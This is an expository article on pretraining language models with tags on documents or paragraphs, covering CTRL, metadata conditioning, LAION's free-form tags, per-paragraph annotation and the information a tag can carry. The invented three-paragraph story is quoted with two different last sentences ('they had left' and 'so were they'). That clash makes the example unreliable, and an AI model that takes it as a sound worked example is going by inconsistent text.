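# Pretraining language models on text tagged chunk by chunk, and steering them with the tags

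## What it means to condition a language model on a tag

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text and uses them to write one small piece at a time. Conditioning the model on a tag means giving it the text so far and a label that describes the text to come, such as its source, topic or style, or whether it is abusive. If the training data are labelled this way throughout, the model learns how text varies with the label, and a user can later set the label to request text of that kind. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained an early large model of this sort, with labels that mostly named the source of a text. Developers have since moved from labelling whole documents to labelling single paragraphs and sentences. A label's practical value depends on how strongly it influences the output, especially when the surrounding text suggests a different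 kind of continuation.

### From predicting text to predicting text given a tag

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, called the context, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again.

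Pretraining fits the model's probabilities to a very large body of text. The loss is the average, over all positions, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training adjusts the network to reduce this loss. Measured in bits, the loss on a single token is 1 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about 10 if the model gave it one in a thousand. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which applies the same next-token training to example conversations.

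Loss masking leaves chosen tokens out of the training loss. The model still uses them as context for predicting later tokens, but it isn't trained to produce them. Developers commonly mask the user's turns in a conversation because they want the model to learn to answer questions rather than ask them.

Ordinary pretraining teaches the model p(x | context), the probability of the next token x given the context. Conditional training teaches it p(x | context, c), where c is the tag. The loss is still the negative log probability of the true next token. Because the tag is present from the start, it affects even the first word of a text, which an ordinary model must predict without any context. Most systems put the tag in front of the passage as plain text or as a reserved symbol (a control token), so the network itself doesn't need to change. For example, in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates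 Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, on a line above it.

### What a model without tags does instead

A model without tags still has to work out what kind of text it is continuing, because the kind makes a large difference to the next word. Probability theory fixes the form of the calculation. Suppose that the training text comes from several sources, and write f for the source. Then

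p(next token | context) = Σ over f of p(next token | context, f) × p(f | context).

The untagged prediction is an average of the sources' predictions, weighted by each source's probability given the context. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used the same identity, with hidden "concepts" in place of sources, to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, apply it to tags, with a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit.

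Suppose a slang word has a probability of 0.02 as the next token on Reddit and 0.0001 on Wikipedia. If the context makes the source 10% likely to be Reddit and 90% likely to be Wikipedia, an untagged model should give the word a probability of 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.0001, or about 0.002. If a run of Reddit-like sentences then raises the chance of Reddit to 90%, the word's probability rises to about 0.018. With the tag fixed to Wikipedia, the model doesn't average over the two sources, and the word's probability is 0.0001.

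A few sentences can shift the weights that far. Going from 10% to 90% turns odds of 1 to 9 into odds of 9 to 1, a factor of 81, and four sentences are enough if each is independently three times as likely on Reddit as on Wikipedia. This is why tags are of interest as a means of control. The weight p(f | context), as Castillo and colleagues put it, "belongs to whoever writes the context", and in a deployed system the context may come from a stranger or from the model's own earlier output.

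The example simplified by holding the 0.02 and the 0.0001 fixed while the context changed. These probabilities can change too, because p(next token | context, f) also depends on the context. If a Wikipedia article has just quoted three forum posts, slang is fairly likely there too, perhaps 0.005, and a perfectly trained model with its tag set to Wikipedia should raise the probability accordingly. So fixing the tag stops the context from affecting the output through the model's guess about the source, but the context still affects which tokens are likely given that source.

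A second difficulty concerns training more than probability. The loss shapes the model's predictions only for combinations of context and tag that occur in the data. Castillo and colleagues' theorem about the best achievable loss has the same restriction. In a corpus with accurate labels, a page tagged as Wikipedia hardly ever reads like a Reddit quarrel throughout. The model's predictions on such a page depend on how the network generalises, and the identity doesn't imply that the tag will outweigh the text, so one has to measure its effect.

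### How much a tag can teach

A model has reason to use a tag only insofar as the tag lowers its loss, and there is an exact limit on how far that can go. Let C be the context, Y the chunk of text that comes next (a chunk being whatever piece of a document gets its own tag) and F the tag. The conditional entropy H(Y|C) is the average surprise that remains in the chunk for a predictor with perfect knowledge of the data's statistics and of the context. No model that ignores the tag can have an average loss below it. A model that reads the tag can get down to H(Y|C,F). The difference is the conditional mutual information,

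H(Y|C) − H(Y|C,F) = I(Y;F|C),

which is the information that the tag holds about the coming text and the context does not. There is such information to be had because the annotator, the classifier or language model that writes the tags, has looked at the chunk before the model predicts it. Each tag leaks a little of the future.

The information a tag leaks about its chunk cannot exceed the uncertainty about the tag given the context. If the context leaves two sources equally likely, the tag can reduce the total loss on the chunk by at most 1 bit. If the context already makes one source 90% likely, the limit falls to 0.47 bits, and at 99% it falls to 0.08. Even the full bit, spread over a chunk of 256 tokens, is only 0.004 bits per token. When the context makes the tag predictable, the model therefore learns very little from it and gets little practice in relying on it. This is also an argument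 against putting a single coarse tag at the start of a long document, since after a few paragraphs the text itself makes the tag redundant.

Designers can widen the gap through their choice of tags or by changing the training text. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) recommends tags for choices that the prompt does not already determine. Castillo and colleagues also splice the training text so that the context is less informative about what comes next.

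The argument is about loss, and a model with a lower loss is not necessarily more capable. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of tag in *Beyond URLs* and found that full web addresses lowered the training loss visibly faster than the rest. They attributed this to copying, since an address often contains words from the page's title, which the model can reuse. Among the other tags that improved benchmark scores, they saw no clear relation between those scores and the training loss.

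The tag also lowers the loss only when it comes from someone who has information about the coming text. If the model guesses its own tag from the context during generation, the guess adds no information, and the lowest achievable loss goes back up to H(Y|C). Castillo and colleagues accept this. They say conditional training doesn't make a model predict better when it guesses its own tags, but does make its output depend on the tag, which is all that steering needs.

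### Reading a tag and predicting a tag

Reading a tag means writing text that fits it. Predicting a tag means guessing from the context which tag comes next. These are separate skills, and the objective shows why. Take a document cut into n chunks, each with its tag in front, so that the model sees c₁ x₁ c₂ x₂ … cₙ xₙ. The logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence splits into two sums:

log p(c₁, x₁, …, cₙ, xₙ) = Σ log p(cᵢ | everything before) + Σ log p(xᵢ | everything before, cᵢ).

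The terms for cᵢ train the model to predict tags, and the terms for xᵢ train it to use the tags when predicting the text. Masking the loss on the tags removes only the terms for cᵢ.

Developers have made this choice in different ways. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, use two control tokens, one for good text and one for bad, and write their objective over the full sequence, so their model learns both to read tags and to predict them. Gao and colleagues mask the tags because training on them slightly hurt later performance in preliminary runs. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a large open model, the developers first trained on both the tags and the text, then masked the tags, on the hypothesis that the model had by then learned to use them. Fan and colleagues separate the two skills by position. A masked tag before the document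 trains only reading, while an unmasked tag after the document trains only predicting, since no text remains for it to influence.

Springer and colleagues divide writing a reply into two steps, choosing a subject and then choosing the words, and use the tag to represent the subject. They train the model on the tags during pretraining but mask them during supervised fine-tuning, so that the model learns from the example replies how to word an answer without also picking up their narrow range of subjects.

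The clearest evidence that one skill can improve while the other gets worse comes from an artificial setting. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated sentences from 32 small grammars. Five two-way choices determine each grammar, and the tag listed some or all of those choices. Half of the training sentences carried the tag, the other half carried blanks in its place, and the loss excluded the tag tokens. The trained models predicted text much better when given the tag at test time. Without it, their average loss matched that of a model trained without tags.

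Although the models had equal loss, they behaved very differently on short prompts. Each model was given the first few tokens of a sentence, with no tag, and wrote the rest. From five tokens, the model trained without tags produced a grammatical sentence 81% of the time, and the model trained with full tags never did. From ten tokens the figures were 83% and 74%, and from twenty-five they were level. For short prompts, simple classifiers trained on the networks' internal activations could recover the grammar from the untagged model, but did no better than chance on models trained with three or more of the five choices in the tag. In terms of the mixture identity, training with tags improved the model's p(next token | context, f) but worsened its p(f | context).

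How far this carries over to real text is uncertain. The grammars are tiny, and because the tags were masked, the model was never trained to predict them. The next-token loss near the start of a sentence was also almost identical for all the models, which is hard to reconcile with the complete failure in generation. Higuchi and colleagues report this discrepancy but don't resolve it. Still, dependence on tags also appears in ordinary pretraining. When Gao and colleagues trained a model only on tagged documents and tested it without tags, it scored 28.8% on a set of hard school science questions, compared with 42.7% for standard pretraining. Their remedy is a cooldown, in which the last tenth of pretraining uses plain text.

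### Tags, prompts and edits to activations

A tag at the start of a text looks much like a prompt, the text that a user types for the model to continue or obey. But a tag has its effect because, in pretraining, people put it in a fixed format before a lot of text that they knew matched it. A prompt relies on whatever the model has learned about the text that usually follows such words. Gao and colleagues compared the two by putting invented web addresses, such as www.factquizmaster.com, before test questions. The average score over ten tasks rose from 56.7% to 57.2% for the model pretrained on tags and from 55.7% to 55.8% for an ordinary one. These differences are small and come from single training runs. The boundary between tags and prompts is also not sharp, since starting from en.wikipedia.org made the ordinary model's output less toxic too, though by a smaller margin.

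In activation steering, an operator changes a network's activations, the list of numbers that represents each token, by adding a multiple of a fixed direction. This direction is typically the average difference between activations on texts with a property and on texts without it. The method requires access to the network's internals but no retraining.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, relate such edits to prompts through the odds used above. On a logarithmic scale, the odds of a hidden concept equal a starting value plus the evidence in the prompt. Examples in the prompt add evidence and an activation edit shifts the starting value, so their effects can add up or cancel out. A model built on this idea predicted the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open assistant, with a correlation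 of 0.98 on held-out data. In most of the tests, the examples or the edit pushed the assistant towards a given personality.

In the slang word example, an edit that divides the odds of Reddit by 81 lowers its probability from 90% back to 10%, and four more Reddit-like sentences undo the edit. An ideal tag would settle the source outright, leaving the model nothing to infer about it. A tag in the text stream only approximates this, because it is a handful of tokens among thousands and the network must have learned to let them outweigh the others. Castillo and colleagues therefore move their tags from the text to a control channel, a separate input that ordinary text cannot write to.

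### The choices a designer has to make

Systems that condition on tags differ in how much text each tag covers, which tags they use, who supplies the tags, and whether the model is trained to predict them. Four of the systems introduced above show the range.

| System | Tagged unit | Vocabulary | Source of the tags in training | Trained to predict tags? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | Sentence or line of code | Two control tokens | Automatic scorers, such as a toxicity classifier | Yes |
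| Gao and colleagues | Document | Web domains | Addresses already in the corpus | No |
| Springer and colleagues | Paragraph | Open-ended labels such as topic or location | A language model | In pretraining only |
| Castillo and colleagues | About 256 tokens | 844 features, each on, off or unspecified | Features found in another model's activations | Yes, through a separate loss |

The choices constrain one another. A tag for a whole document is set only once, so a user can set it by hand. Tags for single paragraphs have to change as the text goes on, so either an outside program supplies a new one for each paragraph or the model predicts its own. If the loss on the tags was masked throughout training, the model has not been trained to predict them.

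## Control codes for whole documents: CTRL and its forerunners

The idea of using a leading token to control the kind of output came from machine translation. By 2017 researchers had trained single networks to translate between many languages, and they specified the output language by putting a token that named it in front of the input. Others used a leading token to name a text's subject area. Keskar and colleagues cite both practices as precedents for CTRL.

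They do not cite *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation* (Ficler and Goldberg, 2017), which had already used labels to steer original writing. Ficler and Goldberg split about a million film reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes into 2.8 million sentences and labelled each sentence for length, theme, sentiment, heavy use of adjectives, first-person voice and whether a professional critic wrote it. Each label value had its own learned vector, and the network received the sentence's six vectors with every word. The labels were therefore a separate input rather than tokens in the text, much like the control channel that Castillo and colleagues built in 2026.

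Ficler and Goldberg also counted how often the output matched the request. Every sentence generated with the first-person label contained "I" or "my", and between 92% and 99.9% of sentences had the requested theme. When human judges compared a sentence meant to be positive with one meant to be negative, they correctly identified which was which 86% of the time. The conditions were favourable because there was no prompt that could conflict with the labels, only the most probable sentences were counted, and Ficler and Goldberg used the same rules to assign the theme and voice labels and to check the results. For sentiment, they gave each sentence the score of its whole review, although an enthusiastic review may contain a complaint, and they suspected that this caused some of the failures.

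They also tested an unseen combination by removing every first-person sentence about plot from the training data. When prompted for such sentences, the retrained model always used the first person but wrote about plot 82% of the time, compared with 98% for the model trained on all the data.

### How the codes entered CTRL's training data

CTRL was far larger, with 1.63 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and 140 GB of training text. At that scale, Keskar and colleagues avoided writing labels by taking their codes from structure the data already had, chiefly the collection each text came from. The codes for collections, which they call domain codes, included Wikipedia, Books for the old books of Project Gutenberg, Reviews for Amazon customer reviews, and Links for a large set of web pages. Several dozen Reddit forums had their own domain codes, such as Horror for frightening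 stories and Legal for requests for legal advice. Secondary codes included the star rating of a review, the markers "Title:" and "Text:" in a Reddit post, and the address of a web page.

Keskar and colleagues treated the text as one long stream of tokens, with the secondary codes wherever they naturally occurred, often at the start of a document. They then cut the stream into sequences of 256 tokens (512 in a second version) and put the domain code at the front of every sequence.

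Suppose an Amazon review of 600 tokens starts at the beginning of a 256-token sequence. The first sequence contains the code Reviews, the rating 5.0 and the opening of the review. The second contains Reviews and the middle of the review, with no rating. The third contains Reviews, the end of the review and the start of another customer's, whose rating appears partway through the sequence. The model sees one sequence at a time during training, so it can learn from the second how reviews read in general, but not how five-star reviews read.

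Every sequence has a domain code, but the code labels the whole collection the sequence came from. The plot summary and the bibliography of a Wikipedia article on a novel get the same code, because no annotator has looked at either. With about fifty codes, the code can hold at most log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, of information about a sequence, which is about 0.02 bits per token. The real figure must be lower, since a few large collections supplied much of the text. Repeating the code was still useful because each sequence began without any earlier context, so the code was informative every time.

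The secondary codes were ordinary tokens in the training text, so the model learned to generate them as well as condition on them. As a result, when Zandie and Mahoor (2021) prompted CTRL for text about politics in *Topical Language Generation using Transformers*, they got a passage interrupted by "Score: 6" and "Title:", which they counted as a defect.

### What the codes could do

Keskar and colleagues demonstrated the codes with samples. Given the words "A knife" under the code Horror, CTRL wrote a scene with a scream and a weeping spider. Under Reviews, it wrote a review recommending the knife as sharp and good for cutting meat. The prompt "My neighbor is" led to a complaint about rude behaviour under Relationships and to a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool under Legal. CTRL could also generate text from a code alone, without a prompt.

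Codes could be combined. When the Reviews code was followed by a rating of 5.0, the model praised a hair product, and when the rating was 1.0, it complained about a flimsy phone case.

Web addresses gave the finest control, because the model was trained on web pages with their addresses in front and had learned how the parts of an address relate to the text. Users could even invent addresses. Keskar and colleagues made up a CNN address ending in "us-president-meets-british-pm" and changed only the year. With 2007 the article was about George W. Bush and Tony Blair, with 2014 about Barack Obama and David Cameron, and with 2018 about Donald Trump and Theresa May. The model had learned to link years to names, but its facts were unreliable. Blair had left office three months before the date in the first address, and the third article attributed Britain's departure from the European Union to Trump.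 In another invented pair, "star-spotted" produced an astronomical discovery on CNN and a sighting of the actress Winona Ryder on an entertainment site. In 2025, Gao and colleagues returned to web addresses as tags, aiming to speed up training.

Some combinations of control code and prompt worked even though they had not occurred in training. When Keskar and colleagues put a translation prompt under the code for a diet forum, CTRL wrote alternating English and German sentences about losing weight. When they put a French title under the Politics code, it wrote a French post, although the researchers had found no such examples in the data. The developers chose these two samples, which therefore show that such mixing can happen but not how often.

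### Running the model backwards to find a source

A model that gives the probability of a text under each code can also estimate which code best fits a given text. Bayes' rule provides the conversion:

p(code | text) ∝ p(text | code) × p(code).

The user runs the text through the network once for each domain code, multiplies the token probabilities to get p(text | code), and ranks the codes by p(text | code) × p(code). Keskar and colleagues first set p(code) to each collection's share of the training data, but this favoured the large collections too heavily, so they gave all codes equal probability. They called the method source attribution. It estimates p(source | context), the weight that an untagged model has to infer, and CTRL could do this without being trained to predict domain codes.

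Many of the results were sensible. The opening of Shakespeare's first sonnet was attributed to Project Gutenberg, and a sentence about a landlord suing for unpaid rent was attributed to the legal advice forum. But a small change in punctuation could change the rankings. For "Global warming is a lie." with a full stop, the top two sources were a forum for unpopular opinions and one for conspiracy theories. Without the full stop, the top source was a forum where people ask for simple explanations, and the conspiracy forum dropped out of the top three.

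This is less surprising given how the probabilities multiply. If each token of a ten-token sentence is 10% more probable under one code than under another, the whole sentence is only 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as probable under the first. A full stop that is four times as probable under the second code reverses the order, and a difference that large is plausible because titles of forum posts often end without one. Keskar and colleagues also warned that attribution measures resemblance, not truth. Contradictory claims were often attributed to the same sources, since people argue about them in the same places.

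### How well the codes controlled the output

Keskar and colleagues did not report how often CTRL's output matched its control code. The available figures come from researchers who used CTRL as a baseline for their own methods, so none of the tests was neutral.

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, compared CTRL with PPLM, their method for steering an ordinary language model without retraining it. Before each new token, PPLM adjusts the activations of GPT-2 (a general-purpose OpenAI model, here with 345 million parameters) to raise the score from a small classifier or a list of topic words. They wanted to test seven topics but could match only five to a CTRL code, because CTRL had no codes for military matters or space. The prompts were neutral openings of a few words, such as "In summary" or "The lake".

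| Measure | CTRL | PPLM |
|---|---|---|
| On the requested topic, human judges | 50.0% | 56.0% |
| Requested sentiment, human judges | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| Requested sentiment, automatic classifier | 96.6% | 78.8% |

CTRL wrote only 100 texts for the topics and 30 for sentiment, so its lead with the human judges on sentiment amounts to two texts. PPLM also had an advantage, because it wrote several candidates and kept the best. The comparison is more useful for showing how CTRL's own codes differ. Judges found all of its religious texts on topic, but only half of those on politics, 40% on science, 35% on computers and 25% on law. These rates are rough, with 20 texts per topic, but the low figure for law fits the way the codes were made. The Legal code refers to a forum where people describe their troubles, and a post about a troublesome neighbour can belong there without being about law.

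*CoCon* (2020), which introduced another steering method, reports higher automatic scores for CTRL, with 86.7% of texts on topic and 81.1% showing the requested sentiment. Human raters, who compared texts from two systems side by side, gave CTRL lower scores, which varied with the other system. CTRL's score for sentiment was 43.3% beside the new method and 73.3% beside a variant of it with weaker control. Percentages from paired comparisons like these, including those in the PPLM study, are therefore poor estimates of absolute success rates.

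Control was much weaker when the prompt was a piece of someone else's writing. *DExperts* (2021) took prompts from ordinary web pages and sorted them by how GPT-2 continued them. On neutral prompts, which GPT-2 continued positively half the time, CTRL's output was positive 62% of the time with the five-star code and 38% with the one-star code, a difference of 24 percentage points. On prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, CTRL's output was positive only 19% of the time with the five-star code. On prompts that GPT-2 almost always continued positively, CTRL's output was still positive 79% of the time with the one-star code. Nobody ran CTRL without a rating on these prompts, so the last two figures don't show how much the code changed its output.

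*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020), which shares three authors with CTRL, found that CTRL's rating codes did not control sentiment when the prompts were openings of book chapters, each at least 150 characters long. Human raters scored the continuations for positivity from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.86 with the five-star code and 2.90 with the one-star code. About 30% of the continuations resembled Amazon reviews. The team also tried the code Books followed by a rating, a combination absent from the training data. The positive and negative versions were usually identical for several sentences, and the rating had no noticeable effect on the mood.

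The likely cause is that ratings occurred only in Amazon reviews, so CTRL learned what a five-star review looks like rather than what makes any text positive. Krause and colleagues showed that the two can be separated. They trained a smaller model on film reviews with a code for each sentiment. When it continued the book openings, more than half of the results resembled film reviews. They then used it only to judge candidates for the next token, applying source attribution to each one by taking the ratio of its probability under the positive code to its probability under the negative code. Vocabulary common to both codes, such as words about films, cancels out of that ratio. A larger GPT-2 model guided by these ratios wrote text that still resembled a book and scored 3.65 for positivity when steered toward positive sentiment and 1.98 when steered toward negative. The smaller model had therefore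 learned something about sentiment that applied outside reviews, although text generated directly from its codes tended to resemble film reviews.

Domain codes had the same problem. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) compared CTRL's Wikipedia code with its code for general web pages, scoring the output automatically for toxicity. With no prompt, the Wikipedia code made the output clearly less toxic, but prompting with the first half of a sentence from the web, about twelve tokens on average, removed most of that advantage. The paper recorded the score of the most toxic of 25 continuations for each prompt. After toxic prompts, this score averaged 0.71 with the Wikipedia code and 0.73 with the web code. After harmless prompts, the averages were 0.49 and 0.52.

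### The fixed list of codes and LAION's free-form tags

CTRL's developers had to choose its codes before training. Zandie and Mahoor point out that adding a topic means collecting text for it and retraining the model. Users could try a word that was not on the list, but Krause and colleagues got poor results with History, Space and Education. Under History, a text that opened with a scientific discovery soon turned into a question about why people eat every day and then into repetitions of the word "eat". These results are mainly illustrative, since there was only one sample for each word. Web addresses partly avoided the problem because anyone can make up a new one, but an address is an awkward way to describe a text.

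*Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models* (Rallio, 2023) describes a project by the open-data organisation LAION that tried tags in ordinary language. The idea came from websites where stories are tagged so that readers know what to expect. The project fine-tuned Google's open model FLAN-UL2 to read about 2,000 words and write a list of tags and a one-sentence synopsis, rather than relying on structure already in the data. For a news article about LAION itself, the tags included "open letter" and "ai research", and the synopsis mentioned a proposed research organisation modelled on CERN. A synopsis can carry far more information about a text than a choice among fifty codes. Users wrote their requests in the same format, with any tags they liked.

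Despite the title, the project further trained existing models with 3, 7 and 20 billion parameters on tagged text, rather than pretraining one from scratch. The two smaller models were each trained on about 2 million examples of 2,048 tokens, or some 4 billion tokens. Each example had one set of tags for its whole length.

Rallio demonstrated a chatbot that became helpful or very unhelpful depending on the tags. The model had no instruction tuning (training on examples of requests and good replies), and Rallio reports that the training data contained no chatbot examples. However, the underlying models must have been trained on many human conversations from the web, so they had been exposed to plenty of helpful and unhelpful behaviour that the tags could bring out. Rallio called the result a "toy example" and gave no success rates. The project still hoped to develop models to score how well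 an output fitted its tags. On the model card, also titled *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, the developers warned that the models could still produce undesirable text.

Rallio also argued that readable tags make a model more open to scrutiny. Companies usually keep the instructions and scoring models behind their assistants private, so outsiders have difficulty finding out why an assistant treats a political subject as it does. An auditor can read and dispute the tags in the training data, whether or not the model follows them.

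## Splitting documents into chunks and tagging each one

Each set of tags in LAION's project covered 2,048 tokens, and a document can change subject several times within that length. Springer and colleagues instead tag every paragraph, from the start of pretraining. They wanted more varied answers from the finished assistant, but the same pipeline would suit any developer who needs a model that both reads tags and writes its own as it generates text.

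### From a raw document to a training sequence

The training corpus holds about 60 billion tokens. Filtered web pages make up 40% of it, and the rest comes from Reddit, news sites, books, Wikipedia, scientific papers, mathematics pages and sets of example instructions. A program splits each document at blank lines, so a chunk is normally a paragraph. The annotator, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, then labels each chunk. It is an open assistant model from Alibaba that has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token.

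Following its prompt, the annotator writes "a short set of informative tags" for each chunk, each in the form key:value. The prompt lists nine suggested keys (topic, domain, language, style, sentiment, action, entity, location and time), followed by "etc.". The annotator picks the most relevant keys and fills in the values in its own words, so the number of tags varies from chunk to chunk and there is no fixed vocabulary. In one passage of fiction, Mrs. Sinclair tells a family that she and Whyn must leave for the city. Its tags give the topic as family relationships, the domain as literature and the action as departure, and they list the characters' names. The prompt includes only one chunk of the page and calls it a "document", so the annotator has no sign that any text came before it.

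Take an invented document of three short paragraphs:

> A storm closed the harbour at Rossaveal on Tuesday, and forty passengers for the Aran Islands spent the night in Nora Walsh's café.
>
> To make Nora's soda bread, mix flour, salt and baking soda, stir in buttermilk and bake for forty minutes.
>
> By morning it was all gone, and they had left.

The annotator makes three separate passes, one per paragraph, and the program puts each set of tags in front of its own paragraph. The result might look like this, with the tags in italics:

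> *topic:travel disruption entity:Nora Walsh location:Rossaveal time:Tuesday*
>
> A storm closed the harbour at Rossaveal on Tuesday, and forty passengers for the Aran Islands spent the night in Nora Walsh's café.
>
> *topic:baking entity:soda bread style:instructional*
>
> To make Nora's soda bread, mix flour, salt and baking soda, stir in buttermilk and bake for forty minutes.
>
> *topic:loss sentiment:sad*
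>
> By morning it was all gone, and so were they.

The last set of tags is wrong because the paragraph is the cheerful end of the story, in which the passengers eat all the bread and catch their ferry. An annotator given only those ten words could easily tag them as a lament.

The model trains on this whole sequence, tags included.

### What each part of the sequence teaches

Write c₁, c₂ and c₃ for the three sets of tags and x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the paragraphs. The probability that the model gives to the sequence is a product of six factors, two for each paragraph:

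p(c₁) × p(x₁ | c₁)

× p(c₂ | c₁, x₁) × p(x₂ | c₁, x₁, c₂)

× p(c₃ | c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂) × p(x₃ | c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, c₃)

The left-hand factor on each line trains the model to predict tags, and the right-hand factor trains it to use them when predicting text. For the recipe, p(c₂ | c₁, x₁) is the chance that a paragraph about a cancelled ferry is followed by one tagged as baking. This is rare, perhaps 1 in 500, so predicting the tags adds about 9 bits to the loss. Given the tags, words like "flour" and "buttermilk" are easy to predict. In an untagged document, most of those 9 bits would come from the opening words of the recipe.

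So tags of this kind mostly move the surprise to an earlier point. Using the notation for context (C), coming chunk (Y) and tag (F) from the account of how much a tag can teach,

H(F|C) + H(Y|C,F) = H(Y|C) + H(F|C,Y).

The left side is the lowest possible loss on tags and text together. The right side is the lowest possible loss on the text alone plus the uncertainty that remains about the tags after reading the chunk, such as whether the annotator wrote topic:baking or topic:cooking. A tagged sequence as a whole is therefore never easier to predict than the text alone, and part of the model's training goes toward learning the annotator's habits of wording.

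The tags are strings of tokens, which the model predicts from left to right. If the annotator usually puts the topic first, the model learns how entities and locations depend on topics. A user can then type `topic:baking` and let the model fill in the rest. Fixing a location and asking for a suitable topic works only to the extent that the annotator sometimes put the location first.

What the model learns about tags depends on where they are placed. If the tags for all three paragraphs came at the start of the document, the model would learn which tags are common in general, but it would never practise choosing a tag based on earlier text. If each paragraph's tags came after it, predicting them would mean classifying text the model had just read. Fan and colleagues trained a model this way with quality scores for whole pages, and it learned to predict a page's two-digit score very accurately.

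In the interleaved order, the tags for the recipe come after the ferry story and before the recipe, so the model has to predict from the story what the next paragraph will be about. Springer and colleagues want this skill because a conversation follows the same order. The user's prompt takes the place of x₁, the tags the model writes take the place of c₂, and the reply takes the place of x₂. When the model proposes tags for a reply, it thus draws on what it learned in pretraining about what can follow a given passage.

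Pretraining only partly matches how the model is prompted. In pretraining, the earlier paragraph has its own tags and usually comes from the same writer as the next one, while a prompt has no tags and comes from someone making a request. A document with no blank lines is a single chunk, so it provides no training examples of tags that follow earlier text. A document of n paragraphs provides n − 1, so most of these examples come from long documents.

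### How large a chunk should be

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, also had to choose what unit of text to label, but for a different purpose. Their labels supervise an internal layer that learns to recognise which of some 33,000 concepts are present, and are never added to the text the model reads. The labelling problem is otherwise the same, and they document it in more detail than anyone else. They chose chunks because long documents often contain several unrelated ideas, which a single label for the whole document tends to reduce to a vague summary. In one of their examples, a web page about Pokémon, a chunk near the start explains a formula for the number of attempts the game makes to produce a rare creature, and another retells a fishing trip from the television series. The annotator labelled the first as an informational guide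 to game mechanics and the second as narrative fiction.

The systems described so far cut their text in five ways.

| Unit | Where the cuts fall | Example | Typical trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | Nowhere | Fan and colleagues | One tag for several subjects |
| Sentence or line of code | At the end of each sentence or line | Korbak and colleagues | Many chunks are unclear on their own |
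| Paragraph | At blank lines | Springer and colleagues | Very uneven lengths |
| Group of sentences | At the end of the sentence that reaches 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code | Madsen and colleagues | A chunk can straddle two paragraphs |
| Fixed number of tokens | Every 128 tokens, as the labelling model counts them | Castillo and colleagues | Cuts in mid-sentence |

With a single tag for the whole document, the soda bread recipe would be labeled "travel", which would teach the model that requests for travel writing sometimes lead to baking instructions. Repeating the tag doesn't fix this. Fan and colleagues attach a page's tag to every 4,096-token sequence cut from it, which keeps the tag in context but doesn't make it more specific. Their broadest subject labels, previously used in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), come from classifiers that sort pages by topic and format. With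 24 topics and 24 formats, there are 576 combinations, so these labels give at most 9.2 bits of information about a page, whatever its length.

Tagging shorter chunks tracks changes in the text more closely but gives the annotator less context. Korbak and colleagues, who marked text as good or bad, scored single sentences because their toxicity classifier was trained mainly on short online comments. A sentence such as "They deserve it" may be harmless or vicious depending on the one before, and a classifier that receives only that sentence can't distinguish the two. For Python code, they labelled single lines by whether they broke the language's style guide, and noted that whether a line does so can depend on earlier lines.

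Castillo and colleagues, who label chunks by another model's internal features, deliberately process each chunk separately. This saves computation and keeps the labels from repeating features of the earlier text that the model being trained can already see. Avoiding that repetition is reasonable, because a model learns most from a tag it can't infer from the context, but the method also causes errors like the one in the bread story. A developer could show the annotator the preceding paragraphs along with the chunk and ask it to label only the chunk, though it would then have to process much more text for each label.

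Blank lines are a convenient but unreliable guide to changes of subject. On many web pages they separate headings and list items, and in novels every line of dialogue can be a paragraph. Each fragment gets its own set of tags, which may be longer than the fragment. Madsen and colleagues avoid this by adding whole sentences to a chunk until it reaches the limit. Their 6.6 million sampled documents came to 44 million chunks, or nearly seven per document. A fixed token count gives the most even chunks. It also means the model needs a new tag at regular intervals during generation, whereas a paragraph ends only when the model writes a blank line. Castillo and colleagues settled on 128 tokens (roughly 256 of their own model's tokens, by their estimate) because shorter chunks need more memory and time. For conversations they cut each turn into 32-token pieces so that they can change direction about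 every two sentences.

Some tags also reveal words in the text that follows. The name Whyn is almost impossible to predict from an ordinary context, but after a tag that lists it as an entity, the model only has to copy it. Fan and colleagues saw the same copying with web addresses. Some copying is useful for steering, because someone who asks for a character by name wants to see the name. But the model may learn to repeat the words in its tags without learning to write text that fits them in other ways. A few entity tags can reveal more of a short chunk than of a long one, so single sentences suit Korbak and colleagues' two control tokens much better than they would suit an open list of names and places.

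Finally, tags in the text stream take up space. In the invented document they account for 21 of 73 words, though its paragraphs are unusually short. With 20 tokens of tags for every 100 tokens of text, a sixth of the sequence would be tags. Springer and colleagues' models take in 2,048 tokens at a time, so tags at that rate would displace about 340 tokens of earlier text. Madsen and colleagues' annotator writes 10 to 15 tags per chunk, which would take up a lot of space if they were included in the text.

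### What the labels cost

Springer and colleagues took about three days to label the full corpus on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors. Pretraining their largest model, which has 2.5 billion parameters, took less time, about two days on the same kind of machine.

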